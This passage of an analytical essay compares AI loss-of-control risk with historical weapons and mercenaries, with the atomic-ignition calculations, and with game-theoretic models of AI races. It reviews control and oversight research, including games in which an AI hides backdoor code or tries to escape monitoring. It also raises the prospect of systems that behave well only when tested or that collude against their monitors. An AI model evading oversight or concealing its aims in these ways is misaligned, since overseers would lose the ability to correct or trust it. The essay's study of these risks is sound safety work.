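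Carthage had tried to prevent such a revolt by hiring men from many peoples, who spoke different languages and could not easily conspire. Polybius thought this helped prevent mutinies but made them much harder to stop, because officers could not reason with a crowd that did not understand them. Carthage kept hiring foreign soldiers, and a generation later Hannibal led a mixed army through years of war in Italy without a major mutiny.

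Russia had a similar experience in June 2023. The Wagner Group, a state-financed private military company, had provided many of the troops for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When the Defence Ministry tried to bring Wagner's fighters under its own contracts, their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. His men shot down several Russian aircraft, and pro-war bloggers counted more than a dozen dead airmen. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that pilots had died but gave no number. Prigozhin called off the march within a day in return for a promise that he would not be prosecuted. He died in a plane crash two months later. The state kept using Wagner's fighters but put many of them under closer official control.

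### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In most of these cases the user kept the weapon and tried to manage it better, but the United States gave up its biological weapons without having suffered a disaster from them. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

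His statement sounds like a government giving up a weapon because it might lose control of it, and that was probably part of the reason. An army that releases a contagious disease cannot stop it at a border. Even a disease that does not spread between people depends on the weather and may linger in the soil. A general who wants to occupy a city next week has little use for a weapon that may infect his own troops when they get there.

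But the government also doubted how much the weapons would add. Before the announcement, every relevant agency had taken part in a six-month review led by the National Security Council, which concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological ones. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

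Nixon may also have wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring germ weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, suggests that defence planners feared poorer states would acquire them as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. In this account, the renunciation was partly meant to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, similarly argued that the United States had nothing to gain from making mass killing cheap.

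The timing also suggests a political motive. Nixon was facing criticism at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and toxic herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing biological weapons let him make a dramatic gesture while keeping both. The war was another likely factor in his decision, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

On the day he renounced biological weapons, Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, and he kept the stockpile. Gas had blown back on armies many times, so a risk to the user was evidently not enough to make him give up a weapon. But gas does not multiply as germs do, and officials thought a chemical stockpile might deter a chemical attack. Most diseases in the American biological arsenal also did not spread readily between people, so the danger of a global epidemic was less relevant to the weapons Nixon had.

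Nixon's exact reasons for renouncing biological weapons are unclear, and they probably reinforced each other. The weapons were hard for an army to use because they were unpredictable, and the United States could easily do without them because it had nuclear weapons. He probably would not have renounced them for their unpredictability alone if his advisers had thought they could win a war.

The Soviet Union faced the same biological facts but made the opposite choice. On 10 April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. In April 1974, before the treaty took effect, it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian agency that ran much of its secret weapons programme. Biopreparat grew to have 30,000 to 40,000 employees, five major military research institutes and several production plants. Its scientists engineered bacteria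 to resist a range of antibiotics, which would also have made infections from an accident harder to treat. The Sverdlovsk release happened four years after the treaty took effect.

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. American intelligence had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical weapons research, and some historians think this made Nixon's renunciation less credible. The treaty had no inspectors who could have checked whether the United States was complying. Prominent Soviet biologists also told the leadership that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons and that the country was falling behind. Whatever its reasons, the Soviet government accepted a danger to its own population that Nixon had given as a reason to stop.

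### How far the precedents apply to AI

A misaligned AI system could combine properties that these weapons had separately.

| | Copies itself | Has aims of its own | Adapts to its user's precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poison gas** | No | No | No |
| **Germs** | Yes | No | Only by evolving |
| **NotPetya** | Yes | No | No |
| **War elephants** | No | Yes | Hardly |
| **Mercenaries** | No, but can recruit | Yes | Yes |
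| **Capable misaligned AI** | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

Chemical and biological weapons are poor guides to misalignment risk. An army that has learned to fire gas in shells can expect the next shell to behave much like the last one. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they do so by blind selection and cannot plan a way around it. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI system might learn about a precaution and get around it deliberately, so a method that had worked a hundred times might fail even if nobody made a mistake.

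NotPetya is closer to AI in its technology. Nobody could recall it, and it spread through connections that companies had set up for other purposes. Both points also apply to an AI system that escapes onto a network. But NotPetya's methods of spreading were fixed, so companies could stop it by installing a patch and separating their networks. An escaped AI system could look for another way in. On the other hand, NotPetya was a small program that ran on almost any Windows computer, whereas the most capable AI models need large amounts of specialised hardware, which limits where they could copy themselves.

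The elephant driver's chisel resembles an off switch. If Livy is right, the driver had several advantages that the operator of an AI system might lack. He sat within reach of the animal's neck and could see at once that it was attacking the wrong side. The elephant did not know what the chisel was for and could not hide its panic until he had climbed down. An AI system might do its damage faster than an operator could react, or behave well whenever the operator was watching. The basic idea still applies to AI. The drivers could stop the animal without relying on its obedience, and they decided before the battle when to do so.

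Mercenaries are the closest analogy to a misaligned AI system, because they understand their employer's precautions and can conceal their plans. Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* that an incompetent mercenary captain will ruin his employer by losing, while a capable one will pursue his own greatness. A government that wants a more capable AI system faces a similar problem if it cannot tell what the system will pursue. Carthage's policy of mixing mercenaries who could not talk to each other resembles proposals to have different AI systems monitor one another. These proposals assume that the systems will not find a way to cooperate, which was one of Ajeya Cotra's doubts about such defences.

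But mercenaries needed food and sleep, and they were no cleverer than the people who hired them. Most wanted money, so employers could usually bargain with them, as Carthage could have done by paying in full. When bargaining failed, Carthage could raise another army of roughly equal soldiers. Some misaligned AI systems might also accept a bargain, but others might have aims that no payment could satisfy. A state facing a superintelligent system might have no equal force to send against it.

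The lessons about people transfer to AI better than the lessons about weapons. At Loos, commanders overruled the engineers' warnings because the attack was about to begin. In Carthage, officials abandoned a sensible precaution to save money. At Sverdlovsk, workers failed to pass on a message about a filter, and their government then hid the cause from the public. None of these failures depended on the type of weapon, so an AI developer could repeat all of them, as could an army that guards its weapons well against theft.

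The precedents also show that states seldom give up a weapon they consider useful, even after it harms them. Britain kept using gas, Carthage kept hiring foreign soldiers, and the Soviet Union kept making anthrax. Nixon did give up germ weapons, but his advisers thought the country did not need them. Supporters of the weapon framing believe that advanced AI will be decisive, so they would find it far more tempting to keep than a nuclear power found germ weapons. They would therefore probably respond to an accident by adding safeguards and carrying on.

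Whether that would be reckless depends on how bad the accident was. Something went wrong in all of these cases, so we cannot use them to estimate how often weapons harm their users. All of the states involved, even Carthage, also survived long enough to try again. Atomic scientists feared that a test could destroy everyone, which is the closest historical parallel to a weapon that might have left nobody to try again, but that danger turned out not to exist. A permanent loss of control would have no precedent, and the habit of adding safeguards after an accident would come too late.

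## The atomic scientists' estimate that a test might destroy everyone

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, worried that the heat might make nitrogen atoms in the air fuse together, much as hydrogen does in the Sun. Fusion also releases energy, so the reaction might spread through the air around the whole world.

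Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to take a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Physics Today, Compton wrote in his memoir that both men thought more experiments were needed to rule it out. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did some calculations. In a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced the others.

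### Why the air could not burn

A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and so does a fusion reaction. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy lost by the hot air. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, although in most such collisions they probably would not.

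Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and that radiation escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that this loss exceeded the gain from fusion at every temperature. The margin was enormous at lower temperatures but shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, writes that the three found this ratio uncomfortably low given the uncertainties.

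But that narrow margin applied only at tens of billions of degrees or more, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a smaller ball before heating it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought that at most 1% would. The first atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project exploded in New Mexico in July 1945 in the Trinity test, fissioned about one kilogram, which was too little by a factor of more than 100 million.

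In a larger fireball, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy, which would help put out the fire. Compton, the physicist who worried most about the fire, had discovered this effect and won a Nobel Prize for his work on collisions of this kind.

The report's conclusion is less confident than its opening. It could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning", and it called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites this caveat as evidence that the Manhattan Project went ahead with Trinity despite unresolved doubts. However, the report is dated more than a year after the test, and the decision to go ahead rested on earlier calculations by Bethe, Konopinski and others, which probably used similar reasoning.

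Later checks confirmed the conclusion. Gregory Breit's group repeated the analysis in 1951, at Teller's request, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that even the oceans could not burn unless they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do and someone set off a bomb vastly larger than any ever built.

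### Compton's three in a million

Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

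The evidence for this figure is poor. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it doubtful how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He said there had never been a three-in-a-million chance, because ignition was "simply impossible". No wartime record of the threshold is known.

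The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan and *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 Guardian article, both give it as one in three million. A technical paper on AI oversight from the same year gives three in 100,000, about 90 times as high.

Bethe sounded less certain soon after the war than he did later. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", rather than impossible. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the earlier concern. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. At Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project,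 was startled by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

By 1945 the leading theorists were probably satisfied that a test could not destroy everyone, but they had less evidence then than they did later. It would be a mistake to treat three in a million as a safety standard that the Manhattan Project applied.

Such a number could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Air either can sustain fusion or it can't, so repeating the test a million times would not produce three fires. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that the chance of a mistake is often the largest part of a very small risk. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, most of the danger comes from the possible error.

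### Castle Bravo

Weapon designers made an error of this kind nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons also broke lithium-7 apart, which produced more tritium and left the neutrons free to cause further reactions.

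Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died within months. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, Clark (2001) recounts a story from a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended almost all of the American tests. Experienced observers 50 miles away supposedly forgot their training for a few seconds and thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

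The ignition calculation could have contained the same sort of mistake, since a missed reaction would be one way for air to burn in a "less simple mode". A threefold error like Bravo's would have more than eliminated a margin of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the more than 100-million-fold shortfall in the energy needed to heat the air. The Bravo designers had made a best estimate of the yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the worst case and showed that even this was far from achievable.

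### Nuclear winter

A bomb can also work as its designers predicted and still ruin the country that uses it. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that burning cities would send huge amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, and after a large nuclear war the temperature in the middle of continents might fall to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan argued that a major first strike could be suicidal even if the other side never fired back, because the attacker's own people would starve.

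Researchers still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. The 1983 model left out the oceans, whose stored heat would reduce the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder effects, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". From 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues revived the theory with modern climate models, in which soot stayed aloft for years. They estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cool the world by more than 1°C. A Los Alamos team disagreed in 2018, after simulating a city fire in which most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group replied that the team had chosen a target with too little to burn. In 2022 a study by several of Robock's collaborators estimated that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill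 more than five billion people.

These estimates differ mainly because scientists disagree about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Nobody can test either on the scale of a nuclear war. An attack on missile silos that avoided cities might produce much less soot. Sagan's claim is therefore plausible for a large attack on cities but much less certain for other attacks.

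Unlike a misaligned AI system, the bombs in Sagan's argument work as their users intend, so better control of them would not protect the attacker. Nuclear winter also shows that a correct calculation can leave out a serious risk. Before testing a bomb, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody worked out in detail what smoke from burning cities might do to the climate until nearly 40 years later, when the superpowers had already built tens of thousands of warheads.

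### A Compton constant for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose calculating a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology includes Max Tegmark. They give Compton's threshold as three in 100,000 but call the story apocryphal. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, borrowed the term for a survey of national security practitioners.

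Engels and colleagues study the plan in which a trusted AI system supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises a still more capable one. They treat each step as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They had AI models play four such games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
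- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for hidden malicious code.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

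The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that it could lose. If the gap in ability is 400 points and neither role has a built-in advantage, one step succeeds about 9% of the time, while four steps of 100 points succeed less than 2% of the time. If the gap is the same but the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps about 58%. A chain of supervisors therefore helps only when the task favours the supervisor.

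For a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | 9.4% |

Debate's result looks the best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

Tegmark has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, according to PC Gamer, and told companies "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". His figure is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but those rates alone cannot support it, because the researchers instructed the supervised system, called the Houdini, to defeat oversight. The games therefore measure how often supervision fails when a system is trying to escape. The overall risk also depends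 on how likely a system is to try, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and that the hidden code was often obvious to people. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because they wrote more working code, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues present their work as a first step and want to repeat it in more realistic settings.

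Their most useful idea may be that the risk builds up, because the chance of staying in control shrinks each time developers take the same gamble. A 1% risk once a year would give people an even chance of losing control within about 69 years, and a 10% risk would shorten that to less than seven. Häggström makes the same point about product releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns that if every company applied that limit separately to each new model, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases.

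### Whether alignment research can bound the risk

The physicists knew the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate an upper limit on the danger, but alignment research in 2026 has no comparable theory. A similar calculation for AI would have to show that no system trained in a certain way could acquire dangerous aims, or that a system with such aims could not do enough damage to matter.

Researchers cannot predict from a training method what an AI system will pursue in new circumstances. Testing doesn't fill this gap, since a capable system may behave well only because it recognises the test. The atomic scientists did not have this problem when they estimated whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, because nitrogen does not behave differently when it is being tested.

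Limits on capability come closer to the physicists' argument. An AI system that cannot copy itself or evade its monitors is like air that no bomb can heat enough to ignite. Casper and Mindermann's judgement in July 2026 that AI was not yet capable enough for a loss of control offers this kind of reassurance. But the temperature needed to ignite air is fixed, whereas developers are working to make AI more capable. The safety margin may disappear within a few model generations, and nobody knows exactly how large it is now.

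Researchers have copied part of the physicists' method. In work on "AI control", they assume that a model may be trying to defeat its safeguards and look for safeguards that would still work, just as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst about nitrogen. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers are already applying control techniques to running AI agents. But nobody has shown with a complete argument that such techniques make a powerful and possibly misaligned system safe to deploy. The paper also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight, the kind of supervision that Engels and colleagues studied, in production.

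*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a monitor that becomes stricter or more lenient after each action, depending on whether the action caused harm, and proves a limit on how often violations occur. The proof assumes that somebody observes the result of every action. That is reasonable for faulty code, which people can test and repair, but a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to adjust the monitor.

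Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, since both called for more research. OpenAI's report concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources. The wording of the two reports is similar, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had calculated how far a bomb was from igniting the air, while OpenAI based its conclusion on tests of what one model could do.

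## When a shared danger stops a race and when it does not

Two governments can both fear losing control of an AI system and still race to build it, because each expects the other to build it anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this reasoning is sound.

### A game between two states

Suppose two equally capable states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. If a state wins the race with a system it can control, it gains W and its rival loses L. If control fails, there is a catastrophe and each state loses D. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and r if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

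A state's expected score is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| **The state races** | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − r)(W − L)/2 − rD |

Suppose W and L are 100, D is 2,000, and q and r are both 10%. These illustrative numbers fit a government that thinks a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as defeat. If its rival holds back, a state that races has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000, for an average of −110. Holding back scores 0, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same.

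If the rival races, racing scores −200, because the equal chances of winning and losing offset each other and leave only the risk of catastrophe. Holding back scores −290, because the state faces the same 10% risk of catastrophe and is otherwise certain to lose. Since the risk is the same either way, racing scores 90 points more than holding back however large the catastrophe (D) is. The state should therefore race, although both states would be 200 points better off if neither did.

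Now let r be 20%. Racing against a racing rival scores −400, while holding back still scores −290. By staying out, the state now halves the risk of catastrophe, which it values more than a chance of winning. With these values, holding back becomes the better reply to a racing rival once r exceeds 14.5%.

### How competition makes each system less safe

The game treats q and r as fixed, although states can lower them by taking more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competing teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

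A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, two teams choose complete safety.

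Information can make the race more dangerous. When the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

Every team in this model has to build, so the result concerns how carefully competitors race and cannot show whether they would agree to stop. A shared danger can still restrain them in the model. If a disaster is much worse than defeat, the difference between winning and losing is small by comparison, which corresponds to low enmity. The values in the worked game give an enmity of only about 0.1. Teams that care so little about who wins have little reason to cut back on safety, since each controls the risk from its own system.

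### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The worked game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when q is low. Racing against a restrained rival is the better choice if q is below W/(W + D), which is about 4.8% with these values.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, derives the same threshold in reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%", because building AGI and using it are the same act. The essay points out that the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

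L does not appear in the threshold, so fear of defeat gives a state no reason to break an agreement that its rival is certain to keep. But Ash also worried that a rival might build AGI in secret. The threshold does not cover that case, in which the state that holds back gets the worst score in the game.

Other models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety always makes a state less secure. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Governments may well think this way, but a model that gives misalignment no weight in their decisions cannot show whether the danger would restrain them.

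In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include the shared danger and find that cooperation is sometimes stable. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other still gets AGI first with probability x.

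A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, so the extra chance is worth 16 points. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual care is stable. But a mutual race is also stable, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

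They also model a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries earn money from ordinary AI along the way, and if careful development earns more, that can outweigh the temptation to accelerate. In the example with c at 10, accelerating gains a country 6 points when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 0.7 points more per round to offset this. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 6 points more. An agreement would therefore become harder to sustain as AGI came closer.

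*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes a third option, sabotage, in a game between the United States and China. In a single round, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Wonder weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the game less stable. Cooperation can become possible only when the game also includes shared risks, such as misalignment, that accumulate over time.

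### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both states prefer restraint. The worked game is a trust dilemma when q and r are both 10%.

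The higher the stakes, the less a state needs to trust its rival. In the worked game, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 45% likely to hold back too. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, 4.5% would be enough. Because a greater danger makes a state willing to hold back on much weaker assurances, Katzke and Futerman think monitoring need not be perfect. A greater danger does not, however, change the best reply to a rival that is certain to race.

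Katzke and Futerman rely on inspection because they doubt that any penalty would stop a state from breaking a promise if it thought its survival was at stake. Inspection leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each state see that the other is holding back. However, it may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this risk is the main reason arms control is rare, because monitoring that reveals enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to help it attack. States could reduce the risk by keeping data centres that could train a superintelligence apart from those that run military AI.

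The trust dilemma depends on racing alone being worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because they count the risk of war and the danger to democracy as well as loss of control. A government that discounted all three would face a prisoner's dilemma, and it would learn from inspection only that it had an opportunity to get ahead.

### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance scholar, is less hopeful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026, two states are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I. If the system is safe, which has probability π, the follower gets a share S of a prize V and the leader gets the rest. If the system is misaligned, both lose D. Their expected scores are:

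- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading scores higher than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both formulas, so it cancels, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". The state therefore deploys when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose that D is 2,000, π is 90%, deployment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. A state will deploy for any prize above about 11, but it expects to gain only if the prize is above about 233. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 120 points by deploying, but it deploys because it would expect to lose 200 if its rival deployed instead. Doubling D raises the top of the range to about 456 and leaves the bottom at 11, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without making either state wait.

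Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. Waiting then scores about 0 instead of −200, and a first strike becomes less attractive the more destructive a war would be.

The cancellation effect holds only if waiting does not reduce the danger. Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. In the worked game, the rival is therefore certain to race, and q equals r. He defends the assumption on the grounds that his model begins when the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start one. The assumption is reasonable for the last days of a close race. Earlier on, the rival might also wait, and in Tan's model more time for safety research makes a safe system more likely. He leaves out this benefit of waiting because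 he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment.

Tan's prediction about warning shots has the same weakness. He argues that an accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would only convince states that D was larger. But if a state is unsure what its rival will do, a larger D means it can hold back with less trust in that rival. States might also learn from an accident that two racing states are more dangerous than one.

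### Penalties and shared prizes

One of Tan's two suggestions for closing the suicide region is to make developers post a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. He calculates that the penalty must be 2D, or 4,000 in the example, to make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both states' losses.

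In that calculation, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned. Under the actual proposal, a developer would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so a deposit of 400 would have the same effect in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments. They would be easier to impose on companies than on a superpower, which no outside authority could force to pay.

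The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed half, neither state would gain by deploying first, and in the example a guaranteed share of about 49% would be enough to close the region. In the worked game, sharing reduces both W and L. If it cut each from 100 to 10, a state would again need only 4.5% confidence in its rival to hold back.

However, nobody could force a winner with a decisive advantage to share. Sharing is more plausible between companies, because courts can hold them to a contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such an arrangement using the model from *Racing to the Precipice*.

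Prize-sharing might also make inspections safer. Tan notes that inspections could let a leader slow down by showing that its rival was far behind. But if inspections showed that the leader was about to finish, the rival might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. It would have less reason to do so if it expected a share of the prize.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Much of the disagreement between these models is over whether r is larger than q. If the first superintelligence could block or control every later one, only the winner's system would matter, and a second racer might add little danger. If each state's system had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, r would be 19%. That is above the 14.5% threshold in the worked game, so a state should hold back even if its rival races. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result if the loser's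 AI can also cause doom.

Restraint is easier still if the danger falls only on the state that takes the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. In the worked game, a state holding back against a racer would then score −90 instead of −290, while a mutual race would still score −200. This assumption may fit a company that loses its customers after an accident, but it does not fit a loss of control that harms everyone.

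In Roussel and colleagues' model, q and r differ. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses might still win and would then build superintelligence safely. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if both states race. If only one of two equally matched states races, the risk is about 12%, assuming a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology.

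Their formulas then give three results for two equal states, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be:

- If it costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If winning brings only 70% as much advantage over the loser, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

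Contrary to Tan's result, the prospect of a sufficiently bad catastrophe stops the race in this model, because pausing makes it less likely that an unsafe system arrives first. But a moratorium would probably be harder to achieve than the model suggests, because a state that paused under a real ban on superintelligence would give up its chance of winning for as long as the ban lasted.

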